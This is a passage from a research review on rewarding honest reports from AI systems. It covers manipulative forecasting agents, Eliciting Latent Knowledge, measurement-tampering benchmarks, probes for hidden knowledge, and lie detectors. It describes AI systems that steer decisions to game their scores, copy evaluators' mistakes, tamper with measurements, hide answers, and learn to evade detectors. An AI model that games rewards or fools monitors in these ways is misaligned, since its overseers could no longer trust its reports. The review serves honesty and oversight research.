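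- The automatic scoring system has to be secure against manipulation.

### Audits

Another approach is to penalize the agent directly for misreporting. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers audits that are more likely to catch a report the further it is from p, the event's probability before the agent says anything. If the expected penalty is (k/2)(r − p)² and the influence is α, the best report under the Brier score is

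p + α(2p − 1) ÷ (k + 2 − 4α),

as long as k is large enough to make the bottom of the fraction positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. In the concert example, the overstatement is 0.10 without audits, 0.05 with k = 1 and 0.01 with k = 9. A larger penalty reduces the distortion but never removes it.

Chan proposes replacing the score with a constant reward and keeping the audits. The agent then gains nothing by changing the outcome, and reporting p minimizes its expected penalty. But the auditors have to recognize reports that differ from p, and if they could do that reliably, they would have little need for the agent. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

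The original probability may also be the wrong standard. Chan considers elections in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Under Chan's formula, a favourite with a 0.9 chance of winning has a chance of only about 0.64 after a report of 0.9. The audits would reward the report of 0.9, although a report of about 0.78 would match the chance that results from it.

### Conditional forecasts

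A designer can also ask the agent what would happen under each possible response to its forecast. The hospital's agent would report two probabilities of death, 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it. Neither probability depends on what the agent reports, so the missing fixed point is no longer a problem.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves when a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist. If the designer knows only which variables can affect which others, the responses named in the question must block every route from the forecast to the outcome. For example, naming only extra care is not enough if patients also hear the forecast and lose hope. In Hudson's more everyday example, a professor asks how much they would enjoy each restaurant but not each dish, so the forecast can still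 influence what they order.

Even when a correct forecast exists, it may not earn the highest reward. The hospital chooses one treatment, so it can score only one of the two probabilities. If the agent honestly reports 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it, the hospital gives the care, and the expected Brier score is −0.16. If the agent instead reports 0.9 without care and 0.95 with it, the hospital withholds the care. Nobody then tests the false forecast, and the agent is scored only on the accurate one, which raises its expected score to −0.09.

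Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that this problem is general. If a decision maker always takes the action with the highest reported chance of success, no symmetric scoring rule gives an expert the right incentives. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, as the Brier and log scores do. They also constructed an asymmetric rule that works. Adding 1 to the Brier score whenever the patient survives would also work here, because an honest agent would then expect a score of 0.64 with extra care and 0.01 without it.

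Boeken and colleagues extend this idea to decision makers who can put a number on how good each outcome is. The agent receives that number plus a proper score, which is kept small enough that it never outweighs the difference in value between two actions. The number gives the agent a reason to steer the decision maker to the best action, and the score gives it a reason to forecast that action's outcome accurately. The designer has to know the smallest possible such difference and be able to state what people value.

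They also propose a score that needs no values. The agent benefits from influence only through f(1 − f), the part of the Brier loss that even a perfect forecaster would incur, so the designer can try to remove it. If n similar patients receive the same forecast and treatment, and a fraction m of them die, then

(m − r)² − m(1 − m) ÷ (n − 1)

equals the squared error on average. An agent penalized by this amount has no reason to prefer predictable outcomes. The method needs at least two outcomes for each treatment the hospital uses, and it does not penalize false forecasts about treatments that the hospital never tries. The lie about extra care would expect a penalty of zero, but so would the truth.

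### Choosing at random

The lie works because the hospital never tests it. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that an agent has a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. The decision maker then divides the score by the probability of the action taken, which gives more weight to the scores for rarely chosen actions.

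Suppose the hospital gives the treatment that looks better 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. An honest agent expects

0.99 × (−0.16 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × (−0.09 ÷ 0.01) = −0.25.

The probabilities cancel, so the agent gains nothing by changing which treatment is likely. A false report about either one only lowers its score.

This would require the hospital to withhold extra care from one patient in 100, even when it expects 90% of patients without that care to die. Hudson doubts that people can commit themselves to choices like this. The rewards also become erratic. If a patient survives without the care, the agent's Brier score of −0.81 becomes −81. The less often the hospital withholds care, the larger these penalties become and the more training data the agent needs to learn from them. Chen, Kash and colleagues also analyse a simpler method, in which the decision maker asks the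 expert to recommend an action. This can identify the best action for many kinds of preference, but it does not provide a probability for each action.

### Competition between forecasters

Hudson's solution uses at least two agents. Each reports a probability for every action, and its reward is its own score for the action taken minus the average score of the others. With two agents and the Brier score, if q is the true probability and r₁ and r₂ are the reports, the first agent expects

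(r₂ − q)² − (r₁ − q)².

Both agents face the same outcome, so the part of their losses that depends on its predictability cancels out. The competitor's loss serves as the baseline, so the designer doesn't have to estimate one, and a single outcome is enough to compute it.

The choice of action also has to give the agents a reason to expose each other's lies. In Hudson's main version, the hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each treatment and then picks the treatment that looks best. Suppose both agents falsely report 95% mortality with extra care. The hospital withholds the care and both get zero. If one switches to the honest forecast of 20%, the hospital gives the care, and that agent expects a reward of 0.75² ≈ 0.56. Excessive optimism fails too, because if one agent claims that only 10% would die without extra care, the hospital withholds it and the honest agent expects a reward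 of 0.64.

Hudson proves that when no agent can gain by changing only its own report, the decision maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and the agents report honestly on that action. Reports about rejected actions need not be exact, though a competitor can profit if an agent lies drastically about one. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with these guarantees must be zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is always another's loss, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. Choosing the action at random can make the agents honest about more actions, and the decision maker can now exclude those it considers unacceptable.

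The theorems assume that every agent knows the true probabilities. If one agent honestly but wrongly believes that only 15% of patients would die without extra care, the hospital's rule discards the other agent's warning of 90%, and the patients don't get the care. Averaging the two forecasts would give 52.5% and avoid this mistake. Hudson proves that averaging also works with two agents if the decision maker's preferences are consistent in a standard sense. With three or more, one honest agent may be unable to shift the average far enough to correct the others.

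Hudson tested the method in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker usually chose actions whose forecasts looked good. The training deliberately let the models learn how their forecasts affected that choice. Without competition, the models became most accurate about the actions taken, because they steered the decision maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum rewards, both kinds of accuracy increased and the decision maker's results kept improving.

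In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two forecasts from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the choice. Hudson produced the two forecasts by randomly switching off parts of the network, and treats their disagreement as evidence about agents with different information. This evidence is limited because two versions of one network probably share most of their mistakes, while separately trained agents might each know things the other does not.

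## Honest reports about states the scorer cannot see

Most of the rewards described so far need a record of the true state. VAGEN's judge, for example, compared the agent's descriptions with positions stored in the simulator. Without that record, the judge could only reward descriptions that looked right to it, and the agent would earn the most reward by learning what the judge accepts.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train an AI system to report what it knows when the people asking cannot check the answer. "Latent" means hidden from those people. Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A prediction model forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake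 or tamper with the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the model must somehow take the replacement or tampering into account. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

### Two reporters with the same reward

The developers can train the reporter only on cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases. The "direct translator" converts the model's own beliefs into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that answer. The evaluator can also be a program, so Friedl and colleagues call the second reporter an evaluation simulator.

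| Situation | Camera picture | Direct translator: diamond there? | Evaluation simulator: diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe (in training) | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft (in training) | Empty stand | No | No |
| Undetectable swap (after training) | Diamond | No | Yes |

If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters earn the same reward. If people make mistakes, the evaluation simulator earns more because it copies the mistakes.

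Christiano and colleagues tried to find training data that would separate the reporters. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the result. The operator might exploit one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera while an observer thinks of three others, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitates a human thorough enough to check all hundred still gets it right, and would fail only later, if the system used an attack based on physics that no human understands.

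Another proposal uses AI assistants to extend human knowledge. Christiano and colleagues reply that training may find useful patterns with much less computation than it takes to explain them to people. A third proposal would have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". Each objection only shows that a proposal could fail, but Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that would still work for systems far more capable than people.

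### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues turn this argument into theorems, using diagrams whose arrows show what influences what. In their weather example, sunshine Y influences three measurements, M₁, M₂ and M₃, such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The agent sees the measurements and a question Q, then gives an answer D. The reward U depends on the question, the answer and the measurements.

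The developers have no record of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to U. They can check an answer about temperature against the report and reward it if it is correct, but they can reward an answer about sunshine only for fitting what they see. The agent may still be able to infer the sunshine from the measurements, because sunshine affects them, as the arrows from Y show.

The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which choose the best policy even after the probabilities in the environment change. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero, the agent learns of this, and its reward depends on a second weather station. A robustly capable agent stops repeating the faulty reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

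### When honest and truthful answers coincide

Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent's honest answers, meaning its best guesses, are exactly the truthful ones if the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which applies to almost all environments of a certain type. If the agent never loses more than δ reward compared with the best policy, its beliefs differ from the correct probabilities by at most Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. When the observations determine the answer, the correct probability of the true answer is 1, so the agent's belief in it is at least 1 − Cδ. If Cδ is below one half, the agent therefore considers the true answer the most likely.

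The condition on observations is strict. Friedl and colleagues require the agent's best guess to be almost always right, and they prove that this is equivalent to the observations giving the true answer a probability of 1. The two-door example never meets this condition, because each sound is right only 85% of the time and no finite number of sounds removes all doubt. The theorem therefore does not cover most of the uncertain beliefs that scoring rules are designed to elicit.

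Honesty can still be the agent's best choice when the condition fails. If an infallible video review checks every call a football referee makes, a referee who wants to be right should make the call they consider most likely, because the reviewer sees what actually happened.

### Evaluators with predictable mistakes

In another of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an agent judges whether code is correct and a human engineer evaluates its answers. The diagram now includes the engineer's verdict E, and the agent is rewarded when its answer D equals E. If the engineer can see whether the code is correct, E always equals the truth. Otherwise, E is the engineer's best guess.

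Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.9 that a program has a subtle fault. The engineer overlooks this fault 80% of the time and never rejects correct code, so the probability that the engineer will call the program incorrect is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The agent expects a reward of 0.18 for the honest answer, "incorrect", and 0.82 for "correct". A proper scoring rule would not help because, as with the faulty sensor described earlier, it would reward an honest prediction of the engineer's recorded verdict. The agent's best report for "incorrect" would be 0.18, even though its belief is 0.9.

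Random mistakes do less harm. If the engineer instead saw the truth but recorded the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the verdict would be "incorrect" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the honest answer would earn more.

Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. This result is narrower than it sounds, because they count an agent as dishonest if it gives even one dishonest answer, and the theorem covers only agents that earn the highest possible reward. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes on 1% of questions, an agent that knows the truth and always tells it earns an average of 0.99 per question, compared with 1 for a perfect evaluation simulator. Training that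 stops slightly short of the optimum could produce either agent.

The theorem also assumes that the answer does not influence anything else that affects the reward, including the evaluator's opinion. An agent that writes persuasive explanations violates this assumption and has a further reason to be dishonest, because it can cause the evaluator's mistakes as well as predict them.

### Perfect feedback in training

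The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Suppose the engineer labels only short programs, all correctly, and people later ask the agent about long programs with faults the engineer would miss. Rewarding truth and rewarding agreement with the engineer favor the same answers on the short programs but different answers on the long ones. An agent that always tries to agree with the engineer therefore does perfectly in training. If the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that do equally well, it may produce this agent instead of an honest one.

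The theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, as far as the developers can tell, training could produce either agent. It follows almost immediately that the developers cannot be certain of getting the honest one. The theorem does not give the probability of getting the other agent, which could be 90% or one in a million.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback method based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But a method that uses only behavioural feedback need not be indifferent. For example, a network's design might make reporting its own beliefs much easier to learn than modelling the engineer. The theorem would not apply if the developers could show this, but nobody has done so for a capable language model.

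Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This makes the impossibility result more worrying, because the problem arises even when nothing needs to be translated. But the positive theorem depends on this assumption. If the agent's world model has nothing that matches "diamond", it is unclear what an honest answer about the diamond would be. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, says its organizers do not know how to translate directly between two models that differ in this way.

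### What training instils

Some researchers object to looking for a reward that is correct in every situation, because such a reward may be neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Training strengthens whatever calculations led to rewarded answers, rather than comparing all possible policies and selecting the best. If an agent starts by answering from its own beliefs, and the feedback is usually right, training may strengthen that habit without producing an evaluation simulator. An agent could also receive perfect feedback and still learn something other than honesty.

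The details of training algorithms support part of this objection. In proximal policy optimization, a common method, the adjustment after an action in its simplest form is proportional to

R + γV(s′) − V(s),

where R is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V is the network's own estimate of future reward before and after the action. If rewards are rare, R is usually zero and the learned estimates drive most of the adjustments. Experiments described earlier also show that training does not always find the best-paid policy. Tan and colleagues' models sometimes answered wrongly on purpose when honesty should have paid more, and sometimes failed to when it should have paid less.

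This weakens the argument that training will produce an evaluation simulator because that agent earns the most reward, but it gives no positive reason to expect honesty. Questions in ordinary language use human concepts, so even an honest agent has to learn how people understand the world. An evaluation simulator can use the same knowledge to predict people's mistakes.

Developers can also try to reduce the reward for dishonesty. They can ask mainly about things they are confident of, give evaluators AI assistance, or ask the same question in different ways and compare the answers. They can also check whether the agent agrees with the evaluator too often. Suppose an evaluator is 85% sure of each of 100 unrelated answers, and these probabilities are accurate. The chance that all 100 are right is about one in 11 million, so an agent that confirms every one is probably not reporting the truth.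 But an agent could pass this check by contradicting the evaluator on about 15 questions chosen at random. The check also requires a well-calibrated evaluator, and evaluators are least likely to be well calibrated on the hardest questions.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Researchers have built test cases in which they know the truth but hide it from the method under test. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of examples, each with several measurements of one outcome. One set turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. A program may remove a diamond from a list and then change the code that reports the list's contents, so that every measurement still indicates a diamond. Another set pairs functions with tests. A function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2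 and 2 + 2 = 4.

Each set has trusted examples, in which the measurements are always right, and untrusted examples, in which they may be wrong. Among the untrusted diamond programs used for training, 40% were real successes and 10% were fakes in which every measurement was positive. The task was to give real successes higher scores than fakes without using the true labels of the untrusted examples.

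One method used failed attempts at tampering. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another does not, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe to recognize such cases from a network's internal activity, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. It did best on a set of stories about an AI system trying to meet a profit target or fool an auditor, but was far from perfect. On the functions, no method did much better than simple baselines. The network there was also poor at predicting the measurements, so it may not have contained much knowledge to extract.

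On the diamond programs, four methods beat the baselines. The paper's text says that none of the four came close to a classifier trained on the true labels, but its summary table says that all of them did. Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering themselves, so the results do not show how well the methods would work against an agent that had learned to tamper while avoiding detection.

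### Models that know better than they answer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in a question and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. For example, when an addition question included "Bob", the models were trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes on questions with "Alice" and tested them on questions with "Bob".

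A probe trained this way could learn to detect either the truth or the answer the model was about to give, since these are the same for Alice. Friedl and colleagues' theorem has the same ambiguity, but here the researchers could see which one the probe had learned. Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the difference between following Bob's errors and following the truth.

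The researchers also trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On average, a probe that followed Bob's errors scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to hard questions scored 0.87. The best easy-to-hard method recovered 75% of this gap, which gives about 0.79. On science questions it recovered only 40%.

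Methods that do not use correct answers did worse. One looks for a feature of the network's activity that behaves like a probability, meaning its values for a statement and its negation add up to about 1. It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions and 15% when fitted to all the questions. Many features besides truth are consistent in this way, including what Bob would say. A detector of unusual internal activity did much better at the simpler task of separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's, with an AUROC of 0.95, although it was fitted only to Alice's easy ones. It can flag a suspect answer but does not supply the right one.

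### Reading hidden answers

A more recent method borrows from a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies this to multiple-choice questions. It takes questions the model answered correctly and averages the difference between the model's internal activity at the right option and at the wrong ones, which gives a direction w. For a new question, the method scores each option by x · w, where x is the model's activity at that option. The option with the highest score is the one the model appears to recognize as correct.

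When eight models were told to answer falsely, the method recovered the hidden answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions whose answers the models did not know and 25% for guessing. It also recovered 93% and 90% of the answers from two models that other researchers had altered to hide their abilities. When Dingeto instead used training to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, its recovery rate fell from 85% to 39%. The method can therefore help distinguish a model that is hiding an answer from one that no longer has it.

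The model also seems to choose answers using the information that the method reads. Adding the direction w to the activity at a wrong option made one model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

However, Dingeto then trained a model to hide its answers from the method. Recognition fell to the level for questions whose answers the model didn't know, though it could still answer correctly when given a trigger. The method also needs a list of possible answers. The tests show that it can find knowledge a model withholds, but they all used questions whose answers people already know, so they don't show that it would find knowledge no human has.

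Other researchers train a second language model to read the first one's internal activity and describe it in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested such readers on four auditing tasks, including one in which the target model gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The readers had to describe information that appeared nowhere in the text, from models altered in ways that the readers had not seen in training. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) provides further test models with known secrets, including one that conceals what it knows about the user's gender. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies readers that developed blind spots for particular concepts after further training. Readers are also trained on answers that their developers can check, which again leaves open how they will answer when developers cannot check.

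### Testing lie detectors and training against them

Testing a lie detector requires examples in which the model believes the opposite of what it says. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that the shortage of clear examples is the main obstacle to progress. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many models trained to lie for such tests do not clearly believe the opposite of what they say. They built 13 models whose beliefs they could confirm from the models' written reasoning.

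The project summary *Did you lie?* reports that four detectors worked better on more capable models when researchers instructed the models to lie. On the 13 models trained to lie, the detectors that used internal activity or word probabilities did much worse. Detectors trained on one sort of lie may also fail on others. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that each of five linear probes gave significantly reversed results on at least one unfamiliar set of examples. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that language models they trained to detect lies did only slightly better on unfamiliar cases than models that had only received instructions.

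A developer could also use a detector's output in the reward. The reward would then depend on something closer to the agent's beliefs, and not only on its behaviour, as Friedl and colleagues' theorem assumes. But it would also reward the agent for fooling the detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this by using a detector when labelling training examples from a set of 65,000 with truthful and deceptive responses. Some of the trained models became more honest, while others learned to evade the detector. The project's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), gives three conditions under which deception fell: the detector caught a high share of lies, the model learned from responses collected beforehand instead of its own latest ones, and a strong penalty kept it close to the original model. The last two make it harder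 for a model to find lies that the detector misses.

### Paying for agreement

A designer who cannot check reports against the truth can compare them with each other. Suppose two agents in the two-door room each hear one independent sound and report a side. Each earns 1 if their reports match. If one agent hears the left side, the probability that the other heard it too is 0.745, as calculated earlier for two sounds in a row. If the other agent is honest, honesty therefore earns 0.745 on average and lying earns 0.255.

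Now suppose there is also a camera, which someone has tampered with so that it always shows the object on the left. Both agents know that the picture is false, but the designer does not.

| What the agents report | Expected reward for each |
|---|---|
| Both report the side they heard | 0.745 |
| Both report the opposite side | 0.745 |
| One reports what it heard, the other reports the picture | 0.5 |
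| Both report the picture | 1 |

Honesty is stable because neither agent gains by lying alone. Reporting the picture is also stable, and it earns a higher reward. The agents can arrive at this without communicating. Because two evaluation simulators that predict the same person's opinion will always agree, while honest agents with different evidence sometimes will not, rewarding agreement can favour the simulators that the designer wants to avoid.

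Simple matching also discourages unusual reports. Suppose the object starts on the left 95% of the time and an agent hears a sound from the right. The other agent will still have heard a sound from the left with probability 0.69, so "left" is more likely to match. Peer prediction corrects this with a proper scoring rule. The designer works out how likely each report makes the other agent's possible reports, then scores those probabilities against what the other agent actually says. A report of "right" implies a 0.69 chance that the other agent says "left", and a report of "left" implies a 0.84 chance. The honest report, "right", therefore has an expected Brier score of −0.214, compared with −0.238 for "left". But the designer has to know the starting probabilities and how reliable the sounds are. The agents can also still gain by colluding. If both always say "left", each scores −0.024, compared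 with an average of −0.147 for honesty.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, does not require the designer to know these probabilities. Each person in a large group gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(share who gave it ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. People also earn a reward for accurate predictions. The formula favours answers that are more common than the group expected, even if only a minority gives them.

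Suppose that 20% of programs have a fault. Each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing the fault in a faulty program and a 5% chance of wrongly seeing one in a sound program. A reviewer who sees a fault expects 20% of the others to report one, while a reviewer who sees none expects 9%. If the program is faulty, 30% report a fault and the geometric average of the predictions is about 11%. Saying "faulty" then scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.113) ≈ 0.97, and saying "sound" scores −0.22. Before knowing the group's answers, a reviewer who sees a fault expects to score 0.34 for reporting it and −0.12 for denying it.

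If everyone agreed to say "sound" and predicted this, the answer would earn ln(1 ÷ 1) = 0, so reviewers would gain nothing from the formula by colluding in this way. But the payment depends only on what people report. The reviewers would earn the same if they all swapped the words "faulty" and "sound", or if the program were sound and 30% of them misread an unusual piece of code as a fault. The method assumes that reviewers share starting beliefs and make their errors independently. Copies of one language model, or models trained on similar text, are likely to make the same mistakes, which would violate the second assumption.

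Friedl and colleagues point out another difference between such payments and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A payment scheme gives an agent with fixed goals a reason to be honest in a particular situation, much as a well-designed auction gives bidders a reason to state what an object is worth to them. The auction only works if the auctioneer hands over the object. In eliciting latent knowledge, developers want training to produce an agent that stays honest after deployment, when nobody pays it for its answers.
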